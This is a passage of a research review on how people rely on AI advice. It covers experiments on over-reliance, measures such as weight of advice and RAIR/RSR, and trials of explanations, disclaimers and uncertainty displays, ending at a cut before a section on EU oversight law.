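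The two analyses differ on whether people working with GPT-4o do better than the model alone. Riedl and Weidmann put the model's accuracy alone at 71% and find that people working with it did better. Kong and colleagues put it at 88.4%, above the 85.1% that people achieved with it. The figures differ partly because Kong and colleagues left out cases in which the AI gave no definite answer. Whether people appear to raise or lower a model's accuracy depends on how the model was tested.

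### Teams and their better member

Other experiments have more often found that a strong AI does worse with a person than alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to do better than their stronger member alone when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved the kind of chatbot people use now.

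Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reviews three. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. The third, from 2026, tested AI that gave either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference sources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

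Pooled results show a modest benefit for doctors. Feuerriegel (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians. Help from a language model improved their accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. Bokov and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses from 2026, including *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. These also found that clinicians did better on average with a model on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the gain varied widely, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, also found a benefit from models that read images as well as text.

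Doctors may benefit from using a chatbot when the Oxford participants did not because doctors know which symptoms to report and can recognise the right diagnosis in a list. If so, medical chatbots are hardest to use well for people with the least medical knowledge, who have the most to gain from them.

### Whether newer models would do better

All the models in the Oxford trial and ChatBench are now far out of date, which is a common problem. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found 18,574 papers evaluating language models that were published between January 2022 and April 2026. They compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points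 a year. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about AI in general.

The size of that gap is uncertain, because most papers do not say when they tested their models. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The Oxford trial included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a few months before Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They posted a preprint in April 2025 and published the journal article in 2026.

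Gringras and Salahshoor did not test whether newer models would change any paper's findings. In the Oxford trial, greater medical knowledge could have made little difference, because the models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario. To improve the result, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make its main suggestion clearer. Current models may well do both, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would help real users. ChatBench gives some reason for optimism. In Kong and colleagues' sample, people gained about eight points more from GPT-4o than from Llama, and nearly all of that difference came from GPT-4o's greater ability.

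A repeat of the trial with 2026 models would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest work tests newer models without human users.

### How the question format changes the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They reported that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Their test made the AI choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that this format partly caused the result. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in several formats.

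The original rate came from only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the original format, the newer models' answers to these cases were not urgent enough 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in their own words. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

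The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks. Every one of those answers was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the written advice was typically for a diabetic patient to check their blood now, get seen that day and go to an emergency department if the readings were high. Two of the six tested models, acting as judges, had to reduce this advice to one letter. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the written answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, so the test scored the first reply in a conversation as if it were the final advice.

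Requiring a model to answer by choosing a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate test on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Because the models generated new answers for each format, Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

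This objection weakens only part of the Oxford result. A different format might have changed how often the models alone chose the right response, and so the size of the gap between them and their users. But the format does not explain why the control group did better at naming conditions, because people with and without AI answered the same questions. Participants also chose their own response from the list, so no judge had to interpret a model's advice. Real patients, too, have to turn a chatbot's conditional advice into a decision.

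### Testing with people as part of evaluation

Fraile Navarro and colleagues want triage tests to let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers. Scripted answers would make the results easy to compare, but they would not show whether a real patient understands the model's questions or follows its advice.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that combines model testing, red-teaming and field testing. In the field tests, people use an application under fairly normal conditions. Running all three on the same application can show whether users also encounter a problem that testers find in the model. The pilot used everyday tasks, such as discussing television series without giving away the plot, so it tested the method more than it measured serious harm.

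## Experiments on following wrong AI advice

When someone gives a wrong answer after consulting an AI, they may have followed wrong advice or ignored right advice. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording the person's answer before and after they see the advice. Psychologists have long used this design, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. In ordinary use, people often ask a chatbot before they have formed a view, whereas participants in these experiments have already committed to an answer and may be less likely to change it.

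### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, but this is a poor measure of over-reliance. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. One user accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts all 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 of the right ones. Both agree with the AI 90% of the time, but the first accepted only right answers, while the second would have done better by accepting everything. Agreement also includes questions that the person would have answered the same way without the AI.

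When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves toward the adviser:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an investor plans to put $100 into a fund, hears a recommendation of $200 and settles on $143, the weight given to the advice is 43/100, or 0.43. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. This measure doesn't count answers that would have matched the advice anyway, but a weight of 1 is still either ideal or harmful depending on whether the advice is right.

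For questions with right and wrong answers, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, separate the two situations:

RAIR = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

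Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores all of it has the reverse. A person who accepted the advice whenever it was right and rejected it whenever it was wrong would score 100% on both.

### A worked example with physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. The AI, called CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a textbook and showed the passages it had used. After answering alone, the physicians saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

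The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of their answers, 498 stayed right, 110 changed from wrong to right, 23 changed from right to wrong and 105 stayed wrong. The table divides these answers by whether CORA was right.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 | RAIR = 110/171 = 64.3% |
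| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 | RSR = 31/48 = 64.6% |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 | – |

In 467 decisions (63%), the physician and CORA were both right from the start and the physician changed nothing. A simple count of agreement would include all of these. When advice could make a difference, physicians took right advice and resisted wrong advice about equally often. If they had simply deferred to CORA, their RSR would have been close to zero.

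Physicians ended up wrong in 61 cases by rejecting correct advice and in 17 by accepting wrong advice. The failure rates were nearly the same, at 36% and 35%, but CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, so physicians had more correct advice to reject. They gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where CORA contradicted one, but those 17 cases were only 2.3% of all their decisions.

The passages CORA cited seem to have affected whether physicians changed their minds. When physicians judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, they accepted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases (77%), compared with 17 of 50 (34%) when they saw no support. They resisted wrong advice in 8 of 23 cases (35%) when they saw support, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when they did not. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues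 found that physicians did not reliably notice when this was the case.

These last figures come from very few decisions, so the 95% interval around the 35% is wide, from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so they can't show that the citations caused the switches. A physician who already doubted their answer might have read an ambiguous passage as support, but might have switched without it. Chanda and colleagues propose testing this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its subject or contradict it, and with no passages at all.

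Physicians also reasonably took apparent support as a sign that CORA was right. In the disagreements where exactly one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) when they saw none. Physicians who saw no support therefore often rejected CORA when it was probably right.

The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without AI or looked them up in a textbook, so some of the improvement may have come from a second attempt. The questions also favoured CORA, because Chanda and colleagues used only those for which it had found enough relevant material, fewer than half of their original set.

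### When the AI is nearly always wrong

CORA contradicted a right answer only 48 times. To study more cases of wrong advice, other researchers control the AI's accuracy. Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied it and called what they saw "cognitive surrender". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) that people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

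Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, while Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether an AI also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle that a character drives. The researchers expected language models to know little about such details because people seldom write about them. Participants could decline to answer any question, and some could also consult StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

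The model answered live in experiment 1a, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, participants saw wrong answers saved from the model. Experiments 2 to 4 also compared a flat fee with payment for accuracy. Participants paid for accuracy earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
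|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), flat fee | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), flat fee | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), flat fee | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

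People using AI almost stopped saying "I don't know". They attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led them to wrong answers on some questions they would have got right alone, as well as on some they would have skipped. They were also much more confident. In Experiment 2, people on a flat fee rated their confidence at 30 on average without AI and 76 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

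In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and the results were much the same. People can therefore be misled by an AI's answer without looking for it, which matters now that search engines show AI summaries by default.

Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. They asked the AI for help on fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and got more questions right. In experiments 3 and 4, payment also made people with AI say "I don't know" about six percentage points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but none of the three experiments confirmed this.

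Even when money was at stake, people relied on the AI too much. In experiment 3, the average participant with AI got 16% of the questions right and about 76% wrong. At ten cents a question, they would have lost about 36 cents over six questions. The average participant without AI would have lost about 3 cents, and anyone could have avoided a loss by answering "I don't know" every time.

The researchers chose the questions because the AI would fail them, so the results don't show how often people are misled in ordinary use. On July 9, 2026, they asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions. All three models got the hardest question wrong, which was about the car in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the others correctly. For example, all three correctly answered that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears her braids around her head like a crown. Someone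 who followed one of these models would probably have done better than someone working alone. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, in which case following its answer would often be better.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

People who use an assistant repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in text chats of up to five minutes and answered those five again.

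The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, using false claims if necessary. In the first four chats, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each chat. On the last question, 95% of participants switched if the assistant had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 other students never saw the correct answers, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to how often participants switched.

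Participants in the earlier experiments had felt unsure about the last question, which made them easy to persuade. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues used the question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. They also assigned feedback at random. The table shows how many of the students who chatted with the assistant switched from their right answer to its wrong one.

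| Assistant's record in the first four chats | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance, so students without feedback again showed no sign of having learned which assistants to trust. Feedback protected students from an assistant that had always been wrong, but it may have made them more vulnerable to one that had always been right, because they had good evidence for trusting it just before it gave them wrong advice.

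Outside a laboratory, feedback of this kind is often missing. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its errors. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer. A programmer whose code fails to run finds out at once, so over-reliance is probably easier to correct in programming than in those areas.

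#### Whether conversation helps

The contrast between ChatBench and an older experiment suggested that being able to question an AI protects people from its errors. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that conversation can also make people more likely to accept them. On the last question, 42% of the students who chatted with the assistant gave up their right answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating its answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply.

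Conversation did help people somewhat in telling true claims from false ones. When students without feedback disagreed with the assistant in one of the first four chats, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was arguing for a falsehood. With one-line messages, the figures were 25% and 32%. Chatting made the assistant more persuasive in both cases, but more so when it was right.

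This advantage for the truth depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Across all four experiments, the estimated persuasive advantage of a true claim over a false one was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident and about one point for those who were 50% confident. People who know little about a subject have the most reason to ask an AI about it, and they had almost no protection against a false argument.

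The assistants in these experiments were instructed to persuade, whereas a chatbot that has simply made a mistake may admit it when challenged. The assistants still abandoned their position in 8% of the chats where they were defending a falsehood. When an assistant did so, it persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71% otherwise. GPT-5, the AI adviser in the fourth experiment, never abandoned its position in 702 chats. The results therefore apply most directly to an AI that defends its errors, whether because it is overconfident or because someone has set it up to mislead.

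Participants also struggled to tell honest error from deliberate deception. After the first experiment, those who had talked to the assistant that was always wrong recognised that it often made false statements, but they rated the two explanations as about equally likely.

### Advice from AI and from people

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared the AI with human advisers, who were participants given the same instructions to persuade as the AI. Across all the chats, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. A record of correct answers also helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers. On the last question, 90% switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

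The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. They also made false statements in 35% of the chats where they were arguing for the truth, compared with about 5% for the AI. Comparing the AI with doctors or physics teachers might have given a different result.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to follow it. But what people say they prefer may not predict what they do. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso and Kappes (2023) ran two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, in which participants played an investment game for money. In each round, players chose how much to invest, received advice from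 an AI or a person, and then made a final choice.

Players' average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human one). This slight preference for humans had no overall effect on behaviour. The mean weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between AI and human advisers. It was a little above the usual figure for advice between people, which Marcoccia and colleagues put at about a third. But players with strong preferences took more notice of the kind of adviser they liked. Players' stated intentions for using the advice predicted their behaviour better than their adviser preferences did.

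In a more recent investment experiment, described in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to persuade participants had significantly less effect. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

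The results of the two investment experiments may differ because Greubel and colleagues used a chatbot that could argue its case, while Musso and Kappes measured how far people moved toward a recommended amount. This explanation would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that chats persuade more than one-line messages. If it is right, an AI's influence comes more from its ability to produce a long, fluent argument on demand than from its being a machine.

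Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-made. They received guidance that was right only half the time and was labelled as coming from either an AI or people. Participants with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from computer-made ones when the guidance was labelled as AI. Pearson and colleagues found no such pattern for guidance labelled as human.

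### How people work when they over-rely

A person who repeats a chatbot's error may have checked it and found it convincing, or may have pasted it in unread, and the final answer alone does not show which. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what 77 people did on screen while they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The tasks were to rank items by their importance for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's replies and measured over-reliance by how much of the false material appeared in each participant's final work.

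The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, then used a clustering program to group similar sequences into five patterns of behaviour related to over-reliance. People who let few errors into their work tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the chatbot's reply and then work more independently. They often edited any text they pasted. People who let in many errors tended to skip the initial reading, return to the chatbot's replies repeatedly and copy whole sections.

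Some participants who over-relied hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that a chance to question the AI is not enough if the only further evidence comes from the same AI. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues could also use a search engine, which would have let them independently check some of the falsehoods.

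The set-up encouraged people to depend on the chatbot. The researchers chose time limits that would make its help necessary, told participants to use it and warned that those who did not take the work seriously might receive less money. Someone who copied a whole section may have been short of time rather than credulous. The patterns are also correlations, so making people edit what they paste would not necessarily make them notice errors. The patterns may be mainly useful for detecting over-reliance while a person is still working.

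### When deferring to AI is reasonable

Following an AI can be the best choice even when its answer turns out to be wrong. In Marcoccia and colleagues' paid experiments, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and earned nothing for saying "I don't know". A participant who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time should therefore earn an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 cents a question, by following it. Answering earns more on average than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

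Marcoccia and colleagues made the AI unreliable because following good advice is usually rational. They argue that deference in their experiments therefore cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This goes too far, because participants had to decide before they knew that deferring would turn out badly. If their experience with other chatbots had been good, they had some reason to expect a right answer. Their mistake may have been to assume that an AI that is reliable on common subjects would also know the colour of a cartoon turtle.

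The effect of payment is evidence that people were also somewhat careless. People with AI got more questions right when offered a ten-cent reward for accuracy, even though the advice was equally bad with or without the reward. If they had already been making the best use of what they knew, the reward should not have helped. The improvement was limited, though, and the researchers did not record whether people checked the advice elsewhere.

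In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of participants followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times out of four. However, participants were on average only 21% confident in their first answer to the last question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Past experience could justify some of the remaining trust. Suppose a person has seen an AI answer 20 similar questions and get 18 right. After four failures, its record is 18 out of 24, or 75%, so following it still seems wise. If the person had seen only five earlier answers, four of them right, the record would fall to 4 out of 9, or 44%, and on a question with two options they should choose the one the AI did not recommend. The four failures happened minutes earlier on questions of the same kind, so they should count for more than older experience with different subjects.

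Deferring is easier to justify for participants who received no feedback. They were right 49% of the time on the initial 30 questions, no better than tossing a coin. Someone who knows that little about a subject loses nothing on average by following an adviser who is right at least half the time.

In the dermatology study, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, while the physicians who used it were right in 608. A physician who accepted every answer from CORA would therefore have been more accurate than the average participant, yet would have had an RSR of zero, which looks like extreme over-reliance. Physicians who always knew when to believe CORA would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94%. A low RSR is thus a sign of avoidable errors, but it does not show that people would have done better by trusting the AI less.

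Accepting all of CORA's advice would be harder to recommend in a clinic. The count weights all errors equally, although a missed melanoma does far more harm than a poor choice of cream for a rash. CORA's success rate was also measured on written questions for which it had found relevant material. Physicians who had stopped checking its advice would be unlikely to notice if it did worse on real patients.

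The stakes in all these experiments were low. Participants could lose only a few cents or a little time, and none of the physicians was treating a patient. Higher stakes might make people check more, as payment did in the film experiments, but the deadlines and heavy workloads that often come with high stakes could make them check less.

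## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

A good remedy for over-reliance makes people accept less of an AI's wrong output without making them reject much more of its correct output, so judging a remedy requires measuring both effects. If acceptance of wrong and correct output falls by the same amount, people have become warier of the AI but no better at spotting its errors.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and its users accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points, users accept 10 fewer wrong answers but reject 90 more right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a missed cancer but not of a trivia question. If the AI were right only half the time, the same warning would lead users to reject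 50 more wrong answers and 50 more right ones. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong that often, which makes general wariness look more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, which might help a careful reader notice mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people in the US. Participants answered eight hard questions with two options each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question they saw a prepared reply from an AI called Theta, and half of these replies were correct. The researchers varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources.

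| Theta's reply | Participants agreed when Theta was right | Participants agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers, but it also led people to accept more right ones. If people behaved the same way whatever Theta's accuracy, showing both would produce more correct final answers than showing sources alone when Theta was right more than about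 57% of the time.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. In the dermatology study, physicians resisted wrong advice less often when a cited passage seemed to support it. A source probably helps only if it can show the reader that the AI is wrong.

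Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, the reply about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. None of the right answers came with a contradiction, so it is unknown whether contradictions would also make people less likely to accept right answers.

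In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same page as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, with two documents available for each claim. Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. These rates did not differ significantly between people who saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or no explanation. Every group had the documents, so the study cannot show how much they helped. To reject a verdict, participants only had to choose "do more research" rather than give their own answer.

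Explanations did reduce reading. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats an explanation's faithfulness to the model, plausibility to a reader and usefulness for a decision as separate qualities that each need their own test.

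More detail can also make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only an overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) and more of the wrong advice (64.6%, compared with 56.2%). Its judgments were more accurate (66.9%, compared with 61.8%) because the AI was usually right, but still less accurate than the 75% it would have scored by accepting every verdict.

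The separate verdicts made people follow the advice more when the two agreed, but had no detectable effect when they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the two agreed. In a real system, agreement may be a useful sign, so following it is not necessarily a mistake.

### Disclaimers and warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it. A third group saw the advice with highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth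 saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
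| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the result rests on two questions and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears on every reply.

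A randomised trial with medical students found no effect from a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After students chose one, they read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. Half also saw the warning, which was prominent and told them to check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

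The trial's title overstates this result. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the feedback was not clearly wrong, and the trial did not measure how readily students accepted either wrong or right output. The students also took little notice of ChatGPT to begin with, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance much. The 95% interval for the odds of changing a diagnosis after a warning runs from about half to about two and a half times the odds without one, so the trial cannot rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

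*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also describes disclaimers as ineffective, but it relied on ratings from 52 people and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to win trust and increase use.

### Expressed uncertainty

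An AI that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful than one that attached a disclaimer to every answer, which doesn't show people which answers are wrong. People do respond to expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". But if the AI doubts its right answers as often as its wrong ones, these phrases make people warier without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

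The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a trivia game in which players saw how an AI began its reply, but never the answer itself, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the question up later. Players relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when the AI usually sounded unsure than when it usually sounded certain. They also relied on such phrases more for mathematics (58.5%) than for law (49.6%), and slightly more when the AI began with a friendly greeting. Developers therefore cannot predict how people will react to a phrase just by matching it to the model's chance of being right. Since players never saw any answers, the game could not test whether the phrases helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

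In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty, with 192 people, eight difficult medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. Shading raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy.

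Showing a score for each step also made people less likely to check other sources. Participants who saw the scores clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and made fewer web searches. They may have taken the scores as a sign that the answers had already been checked.

Highlighting individual words had the opposite effect in Bo and colleagues' logic task, where it made people accept less of the AI's advice, both correct and incorrect. If the study's estimates are right, the highlighting would improve accuracy only when the AI was right in fewer than about 56% of its disagreements with people. In both experiments, the shading reflected the probability the model had assigned to each word. A low probability may mean only that several wordings would have worked equally well, and a model can also assign high probabilities to the words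 of a false statement.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people wait or commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, to encourage them to think about the problem first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it could reduce over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues note that it requires extra effort from users.

People who commit to an answer before seeing advice still over-rely on the advice a lot. All participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and the group that then received plain advice accepted it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong. The rate might have been higher if they had seen the advice immediately, but no group did.

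The implicit answer forces people to think again after they receive the advice. For the logic questions, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 19 percentage points and of right advice by 8, though the 8-point drop could be due to chance. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation. The share of people who moved their estimate at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Most of these declines came from general wariness or unwillingness to do the sum. People also took much longer over the advice.

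### Human oversight in EU law

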